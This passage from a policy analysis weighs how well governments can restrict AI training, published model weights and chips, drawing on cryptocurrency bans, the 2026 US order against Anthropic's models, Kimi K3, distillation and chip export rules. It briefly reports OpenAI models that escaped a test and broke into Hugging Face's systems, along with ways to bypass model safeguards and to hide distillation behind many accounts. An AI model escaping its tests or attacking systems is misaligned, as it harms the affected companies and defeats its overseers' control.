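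In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm on a money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion, which carry up to 40 years, and prosecutors want to retry him on those two. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial is now set for 26 April 2027, unless the judge first grants his pending request for an acquittal. American prosecutors have also charged a third developer, Roman Semenov.

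In arguing for his acquittal, Pertsev's lawyer complains that the state imprisoned him while other people went on using the Tornado Cash pools. Prosecuting a developer can't shut down a program he no longer controls, but it may well deter other developers from releasing one. The same would be true of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

Tornado Cash is easier to restrict than a released AI model in two respects. It hides each user's transactions among those of others, so scaring off most users makes it work less well for those who remain. It also needs strangers to process every transaction. Someone can run a downloaded model on their own hardware without other users or strangers' help.

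### How far training resembles mining

Power draw alone does not distinguish frontier AI training from cryptocurrency mining. An Nvidia H100 uses up to about 700 watts, so the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett thinks a frontier model may need would draw between 7 and 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. China's hidden mining in early 2022 probably drew more than ten times the upper figure. The miners were protected because they could divide that load among many places.

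AI training is much harder to divide across sites than cryptocurrency mining. A mining machine works on its own and sends the pool very little data, so using a VPN reduces its owner's income only slightly. The chips in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results, and over ordinary internet links they would spend much of their time waiting, unless decentralised training can reduce that traffic enough. This is the biggest reason to expect a training ban to hold better than China's mining ban did, since inspectors would be looking for a few big sites instead of thousands of small ones.

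Small operators also have far less to gain from defying a training ban than from defying a mining ban. One estimate after China's ban was that a single mining machine made a profit of 170 yuan, or about $27, a day. Someone with 50 machines could therefore make over $1,300 a day without needing a customer. The owner of 50 AI chips can't train a frontier model with them, and can probably earn more by renting them out legally. Mining also takes little expertise, while only a small number of companies can currently train the most capable models. A training ban would therefore mostly target large organizations, some with government backing, which Swire calls elephants, rather than the small operators China pursued, which he calls mice.

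A miner must also keep breaking the law to keep earning, which gives the authorities a chance to catch him every day, whereas a training project has to stay hidden only until it has the trained weights. Mining also showed how easily computing can move. Before the ban, miners moved each year between Xinjiang and the southern province of Sichuan to follow cheap hydroelectric power, and Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the 2020 rainy season. A training project could not move thousands of linked chips as easily, but it could save its progress and resume on chips elsewhere.

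Bitcoin machines do almost nothing except mine, so an inspector who finds a room full of them knows what they are for. AI chips that could run banned research also run lawful chatbots and scientific models, so an inspector would have to find out what they were computing. China's data centre boom has already given miners spare power and buildings to use, and an illegal training run there would be far harder to distinguish from lawful computing than mining is.

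The Bitcoin network's total mining power can be estimated from public data, so anyone could see in December 2021 that the world's lost mining power had returned, even if nobody could be sure where it was. There is no comparable public data for AI training, and a government might learn that its ban had failed only when somebody released the resulting model.

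## The record so far of restricting AI models

In the summer of 2026, the US government was worried about foreigners using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and about Americans adopting Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Anthropic shut off both of its models worldwide within five hours of receiving a government order. Kimi K3 became free to download in July, and by December officials had not restricted it.

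The difference is partly because Anthropic kept its models on machines it controlled, while Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind Kimi K3, published the model's weights. But Anthropic also had to obey American officials and Moonshot did not, so we can't tell from these two cases how much of the difference came from hosting and how much from nationality.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attacks.

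Anthropic thought the danger was slight. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes its reply that the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic added that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious commercial reason to say this, but Lutnick's letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

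Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time. Simon Willison, a programmer, still had access to Fable at 9:01pm, and he ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute until it stopped working at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other customers may have lost access before he did. Some press accounts put the shutdown 90 minutes after the order, which appears to be wrong. That figure may come from misreading Willison's log, which shows 6:59pm because it is in Pacific time. Reading that as Eastern time would put the shutdown 98 minutes after the order.

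Even at the slower speed, no block on a website has worked as completely as the removal of Fable. About half the active Instagram users in Hobbs and Roberts's sample were still posting after China blocked the site, but a VPN could not restore access to Fable because the model itself was no longer available.

On 26 June Lutnick made an exception allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on rules for these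 models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

He had relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it demand a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence had a factual basis, but found the use of these powers unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over such remote access, which suggests its supporters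 think it doesn't have that power yet. Officials had also applied the second provision, which concerns particular countries, to every foreigner.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The government may now argue that the case is moot, as it did after it dropped the Tornado Cash sanctions. Legion could reply that Lutnick can reimpose the restrictions at any time.

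The order also gave other countries a reason to depend less on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". A government can therefore expect each use of this power to push some customers towards models that it can't cut off.

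### Eleven days' warning

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and said it would publish the weights on the 27th. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings placed the model second or third in the world overall and first at one kind of web programming. It was much cheaper than comparable American models.

Kimi K3 was considerably weaker at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise test results that British and American government institutes published on 23 July. The testers asked models to develop attacks using 41 recent flaws in a browser engine. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.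 The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

American officials reacted angrily before the weights were released. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might use sanctions or the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes other measures that officials suggested. They could declare a national emergency and restrict business dealings involving Chinese models, ban the models from government systems, require companies to disclose that they use them, or have intelligence agencies and financial regulators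 send warning letters. Officials also considered using export controls to stop imports.

Many American companies wanted to keep the models. In a letter to officials, 179 AI companies asked for continued access to open models already available worldwide, "with proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted policies to stop companies based in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Just Security sees this as an indirect way to get rid of Anthropic's main open-weight competitors.

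Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. By mid-November, US officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim was to shame companies out of using the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

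Diplomacy seems to have been a large part of the reason. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that even before Kimi K3 appeared, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In September Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

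The Kimi K3 episode is therefore weak evidence that a ban on downloadable models would fail, since the United States never tried one. It is better evidence that such a ban is hard to adopt once companies rely on the models. In April the chairmen of two House committees cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers many models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so they probably use Chinese models more than the average company does.

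Downloadable models were also catching up in cyber capabilities, the area that had prompted the June order. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers benefit from fear of Chinese rivals, but a federal standards agency also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Mythos 5 was a later model than Mythos Preview, so a lasting ban on it would still have denied foreigners some capabilities, though perhaps not for long.

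### Distillation

The owner of a hosted model can try to spot the heavy use that distillation requires, but a developer could hide it by spreading the work across many accounts. Suppose a developer wants ten million answers in a month. A single account would have to ask about four questions a second, day and night, and would stand out. If the developer uses 10,000 false accounts, each one asks about 33 questions a day, which is normal for a busy programmer. The host then has to find links between the accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions. Proxy networks make this harder by sending each account's traffic through a different internet address. Federal investigators say major Chinese developers used such networks.

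In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale. Officials claimed the company had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from other models and said the model's abilities came from the company's own innovations.

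The claim about Fable looks doubtful. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably contributed nothing, because it had been offline for 18 days in June and came back only 15 days before Kimi K3's launch. Dean Ball of OpenAI also wrote that distillation couldn't explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would benefit if people thought its rivals had copied American work. Neither argument rules out that Moonshot distilled older models.

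Distillation also does less damage than the theft of a model's weights. A thief can run the original model at once, while a distiller has to train a model and may get only some of the original's abilities. A limit on training would therefore hinder distillers too. The House chairmen worry more that a developer can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards.

### Leaks and withdrawals before 2026

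In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, and GitHub removed a tool for downloading the files. But people were also copying the weights directly from one another's computers, so Meta had no single host to approach. Within days, a volunteer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use.

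The takedown requests failed to recover the weights, but Meta's licence still affected companies. In May 2023 the start-up MosaicML said it had spent about $200,000 training a model to match the smallest LLaMA. It advertised that companies could use its model commercially, which they could not lawfully do with the leaked one. MosaicML was also promoting its training service, so the licence was not its only reason for spending the money, but it evidently expected companies to care whether they could lawfully use a model that anybody could find online for free.

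A Microsoft research team had even less success at recalling a model. In April 2024 it published two versions of WizardLM-2, then took them down almost immediately because it had forgotten to test them for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded them and soon posted copies. The licence let anyone share the weights, so the copies were lawful as well as permanent. The team had also promised a third version within days but apparently never released it. It could still withhold that version over the missed test because nobody outside the team had a copy.

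The US government's first attempt to control model weights exempted published ones. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials decided that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. They also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since anyone who couldn't get the closed model could download the better one. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have reduced the range of closed models the rule covered.

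The rule would have mattered most to a company that wanted to store its weights in a foreign data centre. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that Washington has had no legal tool for controlling weights since then. That is roughly true for published models but overstated for closed ones, as the June order showed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese legal scholars who have noticed that American export law still treats posting weights on a site like Hugging Face as publication, so the files can spread without a licence. If Congress closed that gap, it would face the unsettled question of whether weights are speech.

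### Losing track of a download

A seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and published their findings on 20 November.

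People who use an AI product may not know which model it is built on. According to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, Anysphere, the American company that makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A programmer who chooses Composer 2 sees an American company's name, and another company that builds Cursor into its own work may not know that it depends on a Chinese model.

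An investigator can recognise an exact copy of a model by its checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. But changing even one weight changes the checksum, and engineers who adapt a model usually train it further, which can change billions of weights. They also often round the weights to save memory. Experts can still compare two sets of weights and find strong signs that one came from the other, but they need both sets, and a product's customers normally see only its answers.

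Even a company that knows which AI model it uses may struggle to stop using it. The House committees say that replacing a model can take months of work. Their comparison with Chinese telephone equipment is imperfect, because a telephone company has to buy new hardware and send engineers to each mast, while a software company may be able to switch models by changing a few settings and then spend months testing the results.

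The two chairmen are strong critics of China, but they did not call for a general ban on Chinese models. According to Smalley, their plan would bar the models only from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They want an American open-weight programme with access to federal computing because they concluded that no American open-weight model can match the Chinese ones on both price and performance. They also want a standard for recording where models come from, regular tests of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and other parts inside a product.

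The piracy studies suggest that a cheap American model would make such limits much more effective. The bill of materials looks less reliable, because it depends on each supplier knowing what it bought and reporting it truthfully. A company that has hidden a model's origin is unlikely to disclose it there.

### Keeping a model out of lawful business

Congress has already passed a ban of this narrower kind. The defence authorisation act for 2026 forbids the Pentagon and its contractors to buy or use AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The defence secretary can make exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. The law firm Freshfields says the act mainly targets DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, and that contractors must check the origins and ownership of the AI they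 use. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also describes a ban on systems from all four countries, which should cover the Chinese models Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

Under a procurement ban, a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has to promise that it does not use the banned models for that work, and it risks losing the contract and paying heavy penalties if the promise is false. It will ask its suppliers for the same promise, and they will ask theirs. It could still use a Chinese model for civilian customers, but it would have to maintain two systems and prove that it keeps them separate. Many companies would probably find it simpler to drop the model altogether, much as some software firms in the 1990s sold weak encryption to everyone to avoid making two versions.

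Sanctions can affect companies that have no interest in government work. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, American banks could not handle payments to it and American firms could not sign contracts with it. This threat has grown as Chinese developers try to earn money from their open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot wants a share of the revenue from outside companies that host its models for customers. The House committees found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American host that owed Moonshot money under such a licence could not pay without breaking the sanctions, and would probably stop offering the model.

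A company that runs a free copy on its own machines may pay Moonshot nothing. It is uncertain whether sanctions would cover such a copy, especially since the appeals court in the Tornado Cash case held that software nobody can control is not property. A cautious company would avoid running one because of that legal risk.

The Entity List would do much less than a full ban to keep Chinese models out of American products, because it restricts what Americans supply to a listed company, not what they obtain from it. Americans still use models from Zhipu, which is on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the request because it contained real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware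 and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A full ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 to respond to the attack.

The size of the best open models makes exclusion more effective than it would be for small files. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, although rounding the weights further could roughly halve that. Most companies would therefore rent access from a host, as Airbnb does with Chinese models, through approved American providers. A government could pressure these hosts, as MacCarthy argues, and most lawful users would then lose the model even though the file remained easy to find. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, so pressure on hosts would affect them much less.

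These measures would do little to stop criminals, since someone already committing a serious crime has little reason to worry about an American procurement rule. In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the hacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees add that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's new model.

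### China's own controls

China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies publish their best models there. People in mainland China have needed a VPN to open the site since 2023, but they can get many of the same files from mirror sites, which keep copies, and Alibaba runs a large repository called ModelScope. The block therefore probably does little to hinder Chinese researchers. But it shifts some of their downloads to a domestic company that the government can give orders to, which makes it easier for the government to remove a particular model later.

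In China, the government concentrates on hosted models. A developer must submit a model to the internet regulator and show that it meets strict content controls before offering it to the public. Officials have less control over someone who runs a downloaded copy in private. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, doubts that this worries them much. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and a dissident who used one would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write.

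Chinese officials have begun to discuss limits on releasing model weights. At a meeting convened by the country's highest court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Models that bear directly on national security would stay closed or be opened only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiers to the public.

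Chinese officials, as well as scholars, have considered the idea. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. None of this had become law by August.

Cheung and Wang expect some form of tiered system, and they also explain why Beijing likes open weights. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and publishing a model lets programmers around the world improve it. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline without fearing that a foreign supplier will cut them off. That danger must have seemed more realistic after the June order. Openness also helps Chinese companies sell abroad. A Zhipu director said the company would struggle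 to enter the American market without it, because customers there won't trust a model that runs on Chinese servers.

Webster doubts that Beijing will soon crack down on Chinese companies releasing model weights. He is sure that it could stop them, so he infers that officials did not consider Kimi K3 or its recent predecessors too dangerous to publish. A Chinese model that made cyberattacks much easier might change their minds. But China already faces skilled foreign hackers, and a new model would add to the threat only if it reached people who had the skill and motive to attack China but lacked a good enough model. Officials might respond to a biological danger by making developers remove certain training data instead of banning releases. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may also expect any disaster to happen in the United States first, leaving them time to react.

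That last calculation is risky because it assumes that the dangerous ability will be obvious when it first appears in America, and that no Chinese company will have published a similar model by then. According to the House committees, the gap of roughly six months that Webster mentions had already narrowed in cybersecurity by the autumn. Companies could also act faster than officials. Alibaba kept the strongest version of one Qwen series closed earlier in 2026, probably for commercial reasons, but went back to releasing weights with a later one.

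Unlike Webster, Uren wrote in July that the "golden age" of powerful open-weight releases was probably ending, because neither government would tolerate it for long. Zhipu's September release suggests that Webster was right for at least the next two months. But if Beijing does decide to restrict these releases, it will have an easier job than Washington, because only a handful of Chinese companies make these models and Beijing can stop a release before anyone has a copy.

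## The record so far of restricting AI chips and computing services

Every model in these disputes, American or Chinese, was trained in data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. A government that can't recall a published file can still try to control those chips, as the United States has been trying to do since 2022. Its record is the closest there is to a real test of a ban on training, though the aim was only to leave Chinese companies with less computing power than American ones.

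### Why chips are easier to control than files

The supply chain that MIRI wants to police, from Nvidia through TSMC to ASML, is still narrow, though Nvidia now has a serious rival in Google's TPU chips, which TSMC also makes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together could do as much computing as two million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

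Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by an H100's. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. About 16 million belong to Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and a mixed group of other buyers. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China had about two million at the end of 2025, including chips it made itself. These figures show who has the chips more reliably than they show which country the chips are in.

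Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three reasons regulators like to target computing power. Large training runs use enough electricity to be noticeable, sellers can refuse to supply a customer, and engineers can add up the operations a run performs. But he also points out that export controls depend on abilities the controls themselves don't give officials: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when it passes through a third country, and stopping people from renting the same computing power.

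### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes. It also restricted sales of chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the first rules relied too heavily on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. Officials tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision in July. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing of some chips more powerful than the H20, including Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Security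 and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get. Sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China remain banned.

### Counting what got through

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first careful estimate of smuggling in a 2025 working paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Among other evidence, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and more than one seller can advertise the same chips.

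CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) describes a model that combined evidence of smuggling to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

Later estimates are higher. A Financial Times investigation, summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, used sales contracts and company documents to trace $1 billion worth of chips over three months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power at the time.

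Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. Epoch AI says that would be about a quarter of the number China bought legally or made itself, which implies that number is about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips could therefore make up anywhere from a fifth of China's total, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, to well over half, at the top.

Court cases show some of the smuggling routes. In October 2025 a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to the US Justice Department, they falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. The department said they used a front company registered as a property business and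 received almost $3.9 million from China for the exports. If each chip costs about $30,000, the Houston case involved roughly 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The gap with Taiwan exists mostly because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

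The mismatch shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but most kinds of server are legal to sell in China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of these servers contain AI chips because those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The inference is reasonable, but they call this kind of evidence "infallible", which is too strong because some of the expensive servers that reached China in 2026 may have contained chips sold under the new licences.

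Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, say the firm's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s if each needs about 1,400 watts, including cooling and other equipment. The figure is within Epoch AI's range, although it covers most of an additional year and newer chips do more computing per watt.

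Indictments and news stories cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, and the most careful smugglers are the least likely to appear in them. The low end of Epoch AI's range is close to the number of chips that investigators have already traced, so everything above it is a judgement about how many they missed. The estimates also can't show who has the chips now, whether anyone has linked enough of them together to train a large model, or what the chips are computing.

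### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. The Commerce Department's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 put rented computing power outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully let a Chinese customer use chips that nobody was allowed to ship to China. In an early example, iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2024 brokers were arranging overseas computing power for Chinese engineers with "a high degree of anonymity", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation*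 (2024).

The rental market is far bigger than the black market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for commercial rental. Renting about 7% of those nine million would have given Chinese companies as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much they rented, and ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know either unless providers check who their customers are.

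Renting and smuggling can also be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, legally supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, but American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed was still under criminal investigation in November 2026. That month Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. American officials, like the provincial officials who seem to tolerate Bitcoin miners in Xinjiang, sometimes have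 priorities other than enforcement.

### The November rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese rentals of AI chips in overseas data centres, which took effect three days later. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule.

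Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. An owner who bought chips for other customers also needs a licence before switching them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The deadline falls in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to know how many will comply.

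The rule also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip supplies.

"A lot of computing power" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of top speed, that many chips would take about five months to do the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, but more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model that was impressive in early 2025, but not one of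 today's frontier models.

It could try renting just under the limit from several data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unified whole, but gives separate ones their own limits. Hundreds of small experiments are easy to split between separate sites, but a single training run is difficult to split, for the same reasons that make training harder to hide than mining.

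This is legally a trade control, and a Chinese engineer can connect to a Malaysian data centre as easily as before, but the centre's owner may not be allowed to accept her company as a customer. In practice the owner has to check customers' identities, much as British pornography sites now check ages, and also look into indirect ownership. A VPN would not help the company, because the owner needs to know who controls it rather than where its traffic comes from, but a shell company that hides its Chinese parent might. Ansari adds that a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among several others, which may not share information with each other.

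The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, on the grounds that these pose less of a threat. But the chips that run these systems can train a language model, so officials will have to trust the data centre's operator or find a way to see what the chips are computing.

There is another gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies may still legally build data centres and use them from abroad because the chips are not exported, according to Nanos and colleagues. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend export controls to remote access. The Senate has its own version, but IAPS considers that bill's definition of cloud services too narrow in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

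Some suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centre owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. Goldsmith would have expected this, since these companies and banks all have something to lose in America. Enforcement is also easier because officials can threaten a data centre owner's future supply of chips, which gives them leverage they don't have over somebody who already has a copy of Kimi K3.

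Checking the owners' answers will be harder. CNAS (2025) argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, needs more resources, including secure facilities and classified workstations. The bureau now has to determine who owns companies in dozens of countries.

The rule tightened controls on chips. It also formally withdrew the January 2025 rule, which included controls on exporting model weights and which the administration had declined to enforce.

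Brookings warned in 2024 that extending export controls to cloud computing could damage American universities, because giving a foreign student access to controlled technology can legally count as an export. It cited a finding that about 72% of full-time graduate students in computing were foreign nationals. Unlike the June order on Anthropic's models, the November rule mostly avoids this problem because it applies based on where a company has its headquarters, not on people's nationality.

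### Chips denied and capability denied

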